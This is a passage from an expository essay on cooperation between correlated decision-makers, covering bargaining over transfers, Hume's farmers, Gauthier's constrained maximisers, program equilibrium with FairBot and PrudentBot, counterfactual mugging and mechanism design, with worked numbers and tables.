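The third step is hard because Alice has to guess what Bob believes about her. The second is also hard, because she needs to know her influence to choose a plan, but her influence depends on whether Bob's reasoning would lead him to the same plan. For this reason, Treutlein doubts that a party can first settle its conditional beliefs about others and then choose the best act. It may have to make some choices while it is still forming those beliefs.

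### Which transfers both parties accept

Let x be the sum that Bob sends.

Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1, which is positive if x is above $2.

Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − x, which is positive if x is below $2.50.

Any transfer between $2 and $2.50 is therefore acceptable to both parties. Finnveden suggests the most natural choice is the one that gives them equal expected gains. Setting 0.5x − 1 equal to 2.5 − x gives x ≈ $2.33, and each party expects to gain about $0.17.

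These figures are each party's own estimate of its gain, and the actual gains are less equal. If both carry out the plan, Alice gains $1.33 and Bob gains $2.67. A transfer of $3 would make their gains equal, but Bob would reject it because he would be giving up $3 for an extra 50% chance of $5.

More generally, if both parties have influence c, Alice's expected gain is cx − 1 and Bob's is 5c − x. Equal gains require x = (5c + 1)/(1 + c), and each party then gains

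(5c² − 1)/(1 + c).

| Influence c | Acceptable transfers | Equal-gain transfer | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $1.00 to $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.8 | $1.25 to $4.00 | $2.78 | $1.22 |
| 0.6 | $1.67 to $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.33 | $0.17 |
| below about 0.447 | none | none | none |

At perfect influence, each party gains $2 both here and in the $1-for-$3 exchange. Halving the influence reduces that gain to $0.50 in the $1-for-$3 exchange, but to $0.17 here. Bob has no cheap way of helping Alice, so each dollar he sends costs him a full dollar and is worth only c dollars to her in expectation. As c falls, Alice needs a larger transfer to cover her cost, while Bob is willing to send less.

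Adjusting the terms lets the parties reach some agreements that would otherwise fail. If they insisted on the $3 transfer that is fair at perfect influence, Bob would drop out whenever c was below 0.6. With a smaller transfer, they can agree whenever c is above 0.447.

Standards other than equal gains are also reasonable. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default. At c = 0.5, it selects a transfer of $2.25, which gives Alice about $0.13 and Bob $0.25. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, also selects $2.25. Treutlein argues that equal division makes sense only when the parties share a currency that is worth the same to both. Alice and Bob's dollars may meet that condition. Parties with quite different values will usually have no such currency, but they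 can still use the Nash solution, which does not need one.

There is also a case for a transfer of √5, or about $2.24. Alice accepts it if c√5 is above 1, and Bob accepts it if 5c is above √5. Both conditions amount to c being above 0.447, so if the parties have the same influence, this transfer works whenever any transfer does, and they can agree on it without knowing c exactly. It also leaves a little room for error. If Bob estimates his influence at 0.45 when Alice thinks it is 0.5, he loses by sending $2.33 but still gains slightly by sending $2.24.

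### The general test

The parties may differ in how much influence they have over each other, and both may be able to help, at different rates. Let c_AB be Alice's influence over Bob, and c_BA his influence over her. If Alice does her part of the plan, she loses l_A and Bob gains g_B. If Bob does his, he loses l_B and Alice gains g_A. Suppose Bob can scale his part up or down by any factor k, which multiplies both his loss and her gain by k.

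Alice gains if c_AB · k · g_A / l_A > 1.

Bob gains if c_BA · g_B / (k · l_B) > 1.

If both expressions are above 1, so is their product. The factor k cancels when they are multiplied together, which leaves

c_AB · c_BA · (g_A / l_A) · (g_B / l_B) > 1.

Conversely, if the product is above 1, some k lets both parties gain. There is always a k that makes the two expressions equal, and each is then the square root of the product, which is also above 1. An acceptable deal therefore exists exactly when the two influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios multiply to more than 1. In Alice and Bob's exchange, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25. The $1-for-$3 exchange would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 2.25.

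Each party's benefit is divided by its own cost, so the units cancel, and the test works even for parties whose utilities are not comparable. It also shows that strong influence on one side can make up for weak influence on the other. If Alice's influence is 0.8 and Bob's only 0.3, the product is 1.2, and any transfer between $1.25 and $1.50 will do. Alice accepts less because she is more confident that her own participation makes a difference. (For large populations, Finnveden compares each group's influence over the other with its influence over its own members.)

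The test assumes that at least one party can adjust its help freely. If Bob could send only whole dollars, no transfer would benefit both parties at c = 0.5, because Alice gains nothing from $2 and Bob loses by sending $3. Sending $3 with probability 7/9, for an average of $2.33, would solve this if neither minded the risk.

### Following the procedure and then keeping the dollar

Once Alice has worked out the plan, she could keep her dollar and hope that Bob still sends the $2.33. With the earlier probabilities, carrying out the plan is worth 0.6 × $2.33 − $1 = $0.40 to her, and ignoring the procedure altogether is worth 0.1 × $2.33 = $0.23. If Bob pays with probability q when she runs the procedure and then keeps her dollar, doing so is worth $2.33q to her, which is more than $0.40 if q is above about 0.17.

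So Alice should carry out the plan only if deviating would lower Bob's probability nearly to 0.1. When she decides whether to pay, she already knows that she has run the procedure, and the evidence this gives her about Bob is the same whether or not she pays. Only the additional evidence from carrying out the plan can justify paying the dollar. If q were 0.35, deviating would be worth $0.82, and she should deviate even though paying would still be better than never having used the procedure.

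Policy-level reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because "run the procedure and then deviate" is also a policy, with the same value of 2.33q. Alice needs a reason to think that q is low, and the natural one is that Bob has the same temptation. If he reasons as she does, then her finding an excuse to keep her dollar is evidence that he has found one to keep his $2.33. This is plausible for parties who think alike throughout, but much less so for parties who share only an interest in bargaining theory and may differ in whether they act on its conclusions.

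Deviation can also be less deliberate. CLR uses "superrationalizing" for cases in which people are guided by a different rule from the one they think they are following. Suppose Alice believes that she is choosing the fairest division, but actually prefers equal gains because they bring her $2.33 instead of $2.25. Bob's corresponding behaviour is to choose whichever standard lets him send less, so Alice would be wrong to treat her choice as evidence that he will send $2.33.

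### When refusing does not restore the default

So far, refusing has meant that Alice pursues her own interests and Bob becomes less likely to help her. But she might also refuse one agreement because she prefers another. With two parties, the alternative may be the same exchange on different terms, and their demands may then be incompatible. With three parties, two may be able to reach an agreement without the third.

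Finnveden illustrates this with a game in which three players each have a button. Call them Alice, Bob and Carol.

- Alice's button takes $1 from her and $1 from Carol, and gives Bob $3.
- Bob's button takes $1 from him and $1 from Carol, and gives Alice $3.
- Carol's button takes $1 from her and gives $1 each to Alice and Bob.

The players can also send each other money. Before any such transfers, the results are:

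| Who presses | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice and Bob | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Suppose for now that every player has perfect influence over the others. If followed exactly, the procedure selects a plan that leaves all three better off than if nobody pressed. For example, all three could press, and Alice and Bob could each send Carol $2, so everyone finishes with $1.

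But Alice and Bob can get $2 each by leaving Carol out. A plan that gave them at least that much and left Carol with no less than $0 would need a total of at least $4, and the three can produce at most $3. Finnveden therefore thinks Alice and Bob are more likely to cooperate with each other at Carol's expense. If Alice adopts the rule of cooperating with Bob and ignoring Carol, Bob will probably do likewise, which is all she needs. He allows that the outcome might differ in a wider setting where treating people fairly was important.

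At an influence of 0.5, the procedure fails in another way. Alice and Bob's exchange is again worth $0.50 to each of them, but they would have to send Carol more than $1 each to make up for what their buttons cost her. Adding Carol's button doesn't help, because it is worth $0.50 to each of them and she would want another $2 in promised transfers for pressing it. No plan that includes both Alice's and Bob's buttons passes for all three, even though Alice and Bob can gain by themselves.

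Refusing doesn't bring Carol back to $0, because she ends up with −$2 if Alice and Bob press anyway. She might still press her own button, hoping they will compensate her. In Finnveden's version, she would finish with −$1.50, and Alice and Bob with $2.25 each. If influence is perfect and Alice and Bob are treated alike, any plan that leaves Carol between −$2 and −$1 is better for all three than the exchange between Alice and Bob alone.

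Imperfect influence makes this arrangement hard to sustain. Carol's $1 gives the other two $2 between them, and they repay her dollar for dollar. By the general test, 2c² must therefore be above 1, so the influence c must be above about 0.71. Alice and Bob need only one-third for their own exchange.

Carol also needs an unusual set of beliefs to have a reason to help. She loses a dollar each time Alice or Bob presses a button, so evidence that they will cooperate is bad news for her. She must think that if she refused, they would still press their buttons and she would lose the compensation. Finnveden is unsure whether that belief would be reasonable, and doesn't know how to write it into an abstract procedure.

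Treutlein finds the same problem in a game without transfers. If its three players act independently, they get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can instead coordinate and get 8 each, which leaves the third with at most 5. No available outcome gives the first two at least 8 and the third at least 15. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using independent action as the default. He suggests measuring a party's gains against what it could secure alone if the others made the deals among themselves that were worst for it. Deals that waste value just to threaten that party would not count.

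In the button game, that would put Carol's default at −$2 and leave the other two at $0. But if the three then divided the gains equally, Alice and Bob would get about $1.67 each, less than the $2 each they can get without her. So the plan must both correct Carol's default and give Alice and Bob at least as much as they could get as a pair.

All of this assumes that the players know which button they have. If Alice instead judged policies by an earlier belief that gave her an equal chance of each position, she would favour having all three press. At perfect influence, that policy would be worth $1 to her on average, while the exchange between two players would be worth $0.67. She would also be indifferent to how much compensation the player in Carol's position received.

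## An exchange in which one side acts second

In the exchanges so far, each party chose without seeing what the other did. A party that acts second knows what it has received before it decides whether to give anything back. David Hume described such a case in *Of the obligation of promises* (1740). Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each would gain from the other's help with the harvest. Neither cares about the other. The farmer who would help first expects nothing in return, so he doesn't help. The other treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests.

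Suppose Alice's corn is ripe today and Bob's will be ripe tomorrow. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other farmer's by 3. If Bob thinks Alice will return his help with probability x, he expects to gain 3x − 1 by helping, so he should help if x is above one-third. Causal and evidential reasoners agree on this because Alice acts after Bob and can respond to what he did, but they may disagree about what Alice should do.

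### Once the help has arrived

If Bob has helped, Alice gets 3 − 1 = 2 if she returns the help and 3 if she reneges. Her influence over Bob is zero, because he has already helped. She should therefore renege under participation-level reasoning, however alike the two farmers are and however well Bob predicts her. If he predicts well, his help is evidence that she will return it, but that evidence doesn't give her a reason to return it.

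Hume's farmer foresees this and stays at home. Suppose instead that Bob is a fallible predictor. He helps only if he predicts that Alice will repay him, and his prediction is right with probability a. Judged before he decides, her two policies are worth:

Return help: a × (3 − 1) = 2a

Renege: (1 − a) × 3 = 3(1 − a)

Returning help is the better policy if a is above 0.6.

| Accuracy a | Policy of returning help | Policy of reneging |
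|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.15 |

For a benefit b and a smaller cost k, Alice does better by returning help when a(b − k) exceeds (1 − a)b, so a must exceed b/(2b − k). If k is tiny, Bob needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. If returning the help cost Alice 2 instead of 1, he would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

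At the threshold of 0.6, Alice's policy has an influence of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over Bob. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, she needed an influence of one-third. She needs less here because she pays only when Bob has helped.

These figures assume that Bob is equally good at recognising both policies. Let q₁ be the probability that he helps if Alice's policy is to return help, and q₀ the probability that he helps if her policy is to renege. Alice can expect 2q₁ from returning help and 3q₀ from reneging, so returning help is better if q₁ is more than 1.5 times q₀. A trusting Bob might help 95% of those who would repay him and 70% of those who wouldn't. Alice then gets 1.9 by returning help and 2.1 by reneging, so she should renege. A suspicious Bob might help 30% of those who would repay him and 10% of those who wouldn't. Alice then gets 0.6 by returning help and 0.3 by reneging, so she should return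 his help, even though his average accuracy across the two policies is slightly lower than the trusting Bob's.

### When the two methods agree

On the evening before the harvest, Alice can make the same calculation as a participation-level reasoner. If settling on a policy now is evidence of what Bob will predict, she will want to be someone who returns help. But she knows that she will reconsider once she has the help, and Bob may know this too. Evaluating policies instead of acts doesn't solve this by itself, because if Alice takes into account that Bob has helped, the policy of returning help is worth 2 and reneging is worth 3. To return the help, she has to go on judging the policies by what she believed before she learned that Bob had helped.

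She could avoid the problem by leaving a deposit of 1.10 with a neighbour, who keeps the money if she accepts Bob's help and doesn't help him in return. Reneging would then leave her with 1.90, so she returns the help whichever method she uses to decide.

It would also help if she had to decide whether to send her labour to Bob's field before learning whether he had sent his to hers. Sending it is worth 3a − 1 and keeping it is worth 3(1 − a), so a participation-level reasoner sends it if a is above two-thirds. At an accuracy of 0.9, she gets 1.70, whereas a participation-level reasoner who first sees whether Bob has helped gets only 0.30. A policy-level reasoner does slightly better with that information, getting 1.80, because she keeps her labour when Bob wrongly refuses.

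Hume's own remedy is repeated dealing. A farmer who reneges loses later exchanges, each worth 2 to him. If there is always a probability d of another exchange, the expected value of the later exchanges is 2d/(1 − d). When d is above one-third, this exceeds the 1 he gains by reneging. Hume describes a promise as a form of words by which the speaker accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks it. He thought that without such conventions, people couldn't bind themselves even if they could see each other's thoughts. But if Bob could see Alice's thoughts and correctly foresaw that she would repay him, he wouldn't need her to be bound.

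How Bob predicts Alice's choice may also matter. If he runs a detailed simulation of her, she can't be sure that she is the real Alice when she seems to have received help. If she is the simulation, returning the help would cause the real Bob to help the real Alice. So if she cares about the real Alice's harvest and thinks there is more than a one-third chance that she is the simulation, she should return the help even if she reasons causally. She doesn't have this reason if Bob bases his prediction only on knowing her character.

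### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the classic policy-level theory of keeping agreements. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) presents it as an answer to the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who accepts that it is rational to make agreements but asks why people should keep them when they would gain by breaking them. Hobbes answers that a sovereign must punish people who break agreements. Gauthier thinks people can instead change how they choose.

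A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for itself at each choice, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan if it expects enough of the others to do theirs and the result will be close to fair and efficient. Otherwise, it acts as a straightforward maximiser would. Gauthier argues that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser because others will make agreements with constrained maximisers that they would not make with straightforward ones. He therefore judges dispositions by their utility, and lets the disposition determine the act.

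This works only if others can tell which disposition a person has. Gauthier's first version of the argument took this for granted, as Derek Parfit pointed out. In *Morals by Agreement*, he assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can identify their dispositions with reasonable accuracy but without certainty. Uzan-Milofsky reports that he measures translucency by the ratio p/q:

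- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises and exploits her.

The ratio has to be higher when constrained maximisers are rarer. To see how high, suppose Alice plays the $1-for-$3 exchange with someone from a population in which a share r are constrained maximisers. If two people fail to cooperate and neither exploits the other, both get nothing. Her expected gains are:

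Constrained maximiser: 2rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward maximiser: 3rq

Constrained maximisation is better if p/q exceeds 1 + 1/(2r). For any benefit b and cost k, the ratio must exceed

[rb + (1 − r)k] / [r(b − k)].

The following table uses p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, a ratio of about 2.67.

| Share r of constrained maximisers | Ratio p/q needed | Constrained maximiser's gain | Straightforward maximiser's gain |
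|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | $1.41 | $0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | $0.65 | $0.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | −$0.11 | $0.09 |

If everyone else is a constrained maximiser, the ratio needed is 1.5, the same as for q₁/q₀ in the farmers' exchange. Alice then only has to consider whether others will cooperate with her, since nobody is trying to exploit her.

If people can't tell at all whether others are constrained or straightforward maximisers, the argument fails. Suppose constrained maximisers trust a random share s of the people they meet. Two of them cooperate with probability s², and a straightforward maximiser exploits one of them with probability s. The ratio of the first probability to the second is s, which is never above 1.

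The calculation takes r as given, but r depends on what everyone else decides to be. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that this undermines Gauthier's conclusion. On his account, Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and doesn't establish what rational actors should do when all of them are choosing. In the table, everyone does best to be a constrained maximiser if more than 30% of the population are, and a straightforward maximiser if less than 30% are. A population made up entirely of straightforward maximisers can therefore also last.

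Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier assumes people can learn to read each other but doesn't explain how, and that he says little about how they would exclude the straightforward maximisers they detect. She gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one runner suspects a rival of cheating, he can't take steroids against that rival alone. Anything he does in response also breaks his agreement with the honest runners.

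### Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Even if Alice does best by being someone who returns help, it may be irrational for her to return it after she has been helped. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes this objection with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. You become someone who carries out threats, hoping to make me your slave. I protect myself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is the best disposition I could have. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that was rational to acquire, it is rational for me to ignore your threat and die.

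Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. According to MacIntosh's (2022) summary, Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it, and so never rational to form an intention to act in that way. On this view, I should hand over the coconut, because dying is worse than never having become someone who ignores threats.

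Alice passes this test. If Bob's accuracy is 0.9, she ends up with 2 by returning his help, whereas she could have expected only 0.30 if she had never intended to return it. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone usually doesn't pass, since it costs something and the threat has brought no benefit. The test would also release Alice if she learned that Bob helps everybody, because she would then have received the help anyway. (It seems to rule out policies that pay only in cases that did not occur, which matter when chance decides who pays.)

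Gauthier's revision handles the bomb case, but a participation-level reasoner can still object to it in the farmers' case. Alice can no longer choose never to have intended to return the help, so her only choice is between ending up with 2 and ending up with 3. Gauthier answers that a fully rational person can reflect on her standard for choosing and change it, so she need not judge each act separately. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that this is enough to motivate people to act against their interests. She also argues that Gauthier's idea of full rationality already assumes the impartiality he was supposed to derive from self-interest.

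The calculation with p and q can't settle this dispute, because someone who shares Parfit's objection can accept that Alice gains by having the disposition and still say that it will lead her to act irrationally.

### Similarity and prediction

Bob may be nothing like Alice and still predict her well. Correlation through similarity connects her choice with his choice, whereas correlation through prediction connects her choice with his belief about it. Prediction matters only if Bob acts on what he predicts. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability a, helps with probability h₁ when he predicts that Alice will do her part, and helps with probability h₀ when he predicts that she won't. Her influence through his prediction is

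(2a − 1)(h₁ − h₀).

If his accuracy is 0.9 and a favourable prediction raises his probability of helping by 0.5, her influence is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.4. If he predicts perfectly but helps everyone, her influence is zero. Under a simple model, influence through similarity and through prediction can be added. In the game between two civilisations, where the threshold is 0.5, a player with 0.2 from similarity and 0.35 from prediction has a total of 0.55 and should cooperate, although neither would be enough alone.

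This kind of reciprocity resembles an ordinary trade, in which a seller hands over a toaster only because the buyer pays for it. When the parties can't deal face to face, each can still follow a rule of cooperating with those it expects to cooperate. People can't easily predict each other this well without better technology, unless they can make commitments that others can check.

If Bob is a poor predictor, he may know only that Alice belongs to a group of 100 people he cannot tell apart. Even if he correctly estimates how many of them return help, changing Alice's policy alone changes his estimate by just one percentage point. But if her decision to return help is evidence that another 40% of the group will too, it is also evidence that his estimate will be 40 percentage points higher. Her similarity to the others then gives her influence over Bob, even if he resembles none of them. This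 requires Bob's estimate to track what the group does, and Alice not to know it already.

Correlation from similarity and correlation from prediction can be hard to separate in practice. A habit of kindness, for example, may have survived because people kept meeting others who were kind for the same reasons. The habit is partly a similarity between these people and partly an implicit prediction of how others will behave.

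### Programs that read each other

Prediction is more complicated when both parties base their choices on it. If Alice pays only if she predicts that Bob will, and Bob pays only if he predicts that she will, each has to predict a prediction about itself. Game theorists study this with games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits the definition to Moshe Tennenholtz.

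The simplest cooperative program pays if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it in the $1-for-$3 exchange, each gets $2. A player who submits anything else against it gets $0 at best. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* notes, adding a comment to one copy of the code stops the other copy from paying.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that don't have to be identical. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots both find such proofs and cooperate, which is guaranteed by a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. If the FairBots simulated each other instead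 of looking for proofs, they would never finish, since each would have to work out what the other will do.

Suppose Alice and Bob submit differently written FairBots. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates, and B the statement that Bob's does.

1. If B is provable, Alice's program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
2. If A is provable, Bob's program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
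3. So if "A and B" is provable, both A and B are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided the systems share enough logic. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same cooperative equilibrium and makes the same assumption.

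A player needs neither evidential reasoning nor any resemblance to the other player to choose FairBot. Her choice of program affects what the other program does, because the other program reads hers. Her program then follows its instructions without re-evaluating whether they maximise her utility, so Alice's temptation to renege doesn't arise. In the farmers' exchange, Bob's program could run Alice's program with the input that Bob has helped, and help if the output is that Alice helps in return. This doesn't cause an endless loop, because her program responds to Bob's help and doesn't need to predict it.

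FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect without risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. However, Barasz and colleagues find several obstacles to showing that any such program is the best one to submit.

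### What readable programs leave unsettled

Program equilibrium does not determine the terms of an agreement. In a 2026 podcast interview, Filan's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld explains that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other does so only 60% of the time. In the $1-for-$3 exchange, they would then gain $0.80 and $2.40 on average. The first player accepts because the other's program would punish any change by always refusing to cooperate.

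The proofs may also be hard to find. A real program can't search forever, but according to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch has shown that two programs can cooperate even if their searches are limited and differ in length, as long as both searches are long enough. Oesterheld is less sure which programs anyone could prove things about in practice. Filan suggests that the proofs stand in for well-founded beliefs, but neither he nor Oesterheld knows whether an equivalent of Löb's theorem would hold for beliefs that aren't proven. In his own work, Oesterheld looks for programs that simulate each other without getting stuck in a loop.

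Oesterheld told Filan that researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want. They agree that an extra space in the code shouldn't end cooperation, but they haven't settled how a program should respond to an opponent that defects 5% of the time. In an early tournament, many programs treated particular words in their opponents' code as a sign of cooperation, and Oesterheld recalls that the winner included those words but defected.

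Players must also be willing to let others read their programs. Firms that trade shares by algorithm keep their code secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Oesterheld thinks the model applies most directly to AI systems whose owners publish the source code. He also thinks governments partly resemble such systems, because their constitutions and laws let others predict some of what they will do.

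## An agreement in which chance decides who pays

A farmer who returns help has already been helped, but some agreements require a party to pay when it has received nothing and never will. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether Alice or Bob can pay $1 to give the other $10, and the other has no choice to make. They will never deal again, and each has an influence of 0.5 over the other's policy.

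Before the toss, Alice compares the policy "pay if chosen" with never paying. Half the time the coin picks her, and the policy costs her $1. The other half it picks Bob, and her policy raises the probability that he sends her $10 by c. Compared with refusing, the policy is worth

0.5 × 10c − 0.5 × 1 = 5c − 0.5.

That is $2 at c = 0.5, and it is positive whenever c is above 0.1.

If both could pay, joining would be worth 10c − 1, which is $4 at c = 0.5 and is also positive when c is above 0.1. The coin halves both the expected cost and the expected benefit, so the agreement is worth half as much but the threshold stays the same.

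Once the coin has picked Alice, Bob has no payment to make, so paying costs her $1 even if her influence on him is perfect. Her paying may still be excellent evidence that he would have paid if the coin had picked him, but she gains nothing from that. Judging her policy instead of her act makes no difference, because the policy is also worth −$1 given what she knows after the toss. The verdict before the toss differs only because she doesn't yet know whom the coin will pick.

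A hint about the coin has an intermediate effect. If it picks Alice with probability h, the policy is worth 10c(1 − h) − h to her. At c = 0.5, the values are:

| Probability that the coin picks Alice | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 0.70 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| 0.80 | $0.20 | $3.80 |
| 0.90 | −$0.40 | $4.40 |
| 1.00 | −$1.00 | $5.00 |

The two values always add up to $4, so the hint only moves the gain from Alice to Bob. Above five-sixths, Alice has no reason to join, so Bob doesn't receive his gain, which depends on her paying.

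A reasoner who judges single acts by a prior can miscalculate. Suppose Alice starts with four equally likely combinations, in which the coin picks either her or Bob and she is inclined either to pay or to refuse. To suppose "if the coin picks me, I pay", she might strike out the combination in which it picks her and she refuses. The coin picks her in only one of the remaining three, so supposing something about her own conduct has made it look less likely that she will have to pay, and paying now seems to be worth (2/3) × 5 − 1/3 = $3. She should keep the probability that the coin picks her at one-half and change only what she does when it picks her.

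### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes the best-known case of this kind. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once you know the coin came up tails, paying only loses you $100.

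Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. You learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract penalising refusal. The coin is also deterministic, so you can't tell yourself that another version of you is collecting the $10,000 in another quantum branch.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying is better when 5,000(2a − 1) exceeds 50, so a must be above 0.505. The policy's influence is 2a − 1, and it only has to exceed 0.01 because the prize is a hundred times the payment.

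LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that agents following causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, while those following updateless decision theory pay. It also reports that the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the problem keeps coming up. A causal reasoner can agree, because in the coin agreement every further toss is worth $4.50 to each party if both always pay. If refusing would end the arrangement, Alice should pay her dollar whenever the probability of one more toss is above about 0.22.

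Alice's dollar also gives Bob $10, whereas nobody needs Omega's $100. If she valued Bob's money at more than a tenth of her own, she would pay even without any influence, and this may be part of why we feel she ought to pay. An everyday version that one of Nesov's readers proposed has the same problem. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, and while you are out, a neighbour spends $100 on one of them for you. It loses, and he asks for his money. Another reader thought you would owe it to him. But you also want to keep up the friendship and have neighbours go on doing such favours. It also isn't clear that he would have kept the winnings from somebody who wouldn't have repaid him.

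### Who receives the gain

In the farmers' exchange, Alice only has to return help that she has received, and if Bob predicts perfectly, the policy of returning it never leaves her worse off. In the coin agreement, the policy "pay if chosen" costs her a dollar every time she has to act on it. She gains from the policy only when the coin picks Bob, and when she has to pay, she already knows that it picked her instead.

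A decision theory can therefore be updateless in the farmers' case but not in the coin's, and there is some reason to treat the two cases differently. With a perfect predictor, the farmers' gain doesn't depend on Alice's prior, whereas the gain from the coin agreement depends entirely on it and becomes a loss at a 90% chance of having to pay. Gauthier's revised test also separates the two cases. It rules out paying once the coin has picked Alice, because paying leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had never formed the intention to pay.

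A symmetrical version of Omega's game seems to close this gap. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays finishes $9,900 ahead every time, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This seems to prove that it is better to care about the outcome that didn't happen.

But a participation-level reasoner may pay here too. If she doesn't yet know what she will do, paying on heads is evidence that she would have paid on tails, and it has to raise that probability by only one percentage point to be worth $100. If Omega charges $200 on tails, the two decisions are less alike, but she would refuse on heads only if the evidence became very weak. She can accept how the coin landed, and only has to notice that her decisions in the two cases are correlated.

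### Before and after the parties know their types

Economists distinguish between judging an agreement before anyone knows their own type (ex ante) and judging it when each person knows only their own type (interim). *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and in whether they account for people needing a reason to be honest.

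Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a seller has one object to sell to one buyer. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller, and $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls the $80 seller and the $20 buyer "strong" because they will accept fewer prices, and the other two "weak". A mediator asks both for their values and then proposes a price or no trade.

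If the mediator just split the difference, a weak seller could expect $30 by being honest and $45 by pretending to be strong. To keep people honest, the mediator must sometimes let a good trade between a weak party and a strong one fall through. Three of the possible plans are:

| Chance of trade between weak and strong | Strong party expects | Weak party expects | Average before types are known |
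|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 5/8 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $15.63 |
| 1/2 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $15.00 |

Before they know their values, both parties prefer the plan in the top row, and no plan that gives them reason to report their values honestly would give both of them more. A seller who knows that the object is worth $80 to him gets nothing from that plan and prefers the one in the bottom row. Myerson counts all three plans as efficient at the interim stage, because no other plan that induces honest reports is better for every type of buyer and seller.

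The strong seller is in a position like Alice's after the toss, since he has learned that he drew the worse role. But he breaks even, because Myerson requires that no type lose by taking part. The coin agreement can't meet that requirement, because whichever party the coin picks loses by taking part. By this standard, Alice and Bob would need to sign an enforceable contract before the toss.

Holmstrom and Myerson show that people may unanimously reject an efficient rule, and they define "durable" rules that resist this. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how private information interacts with when people commit themselves, including the case where they can agree before they observe that information. This case matters here because people may be able to sign an agreement at that earlier stage. None of this requires anyone to honour, without enforcement, an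 agreement they would have made only at that stage.

Even an enforceable contract is worth less to one party if the other may have already seen the result of the coin toss. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice knows the result. If she knows, she signs only when Bob has to pay, so once she signs, he should raise his probability of having to pay from one-half to two-thirds. The contract's expected value to him falls from $4.50 to $2.67.

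### Information that arrives too early

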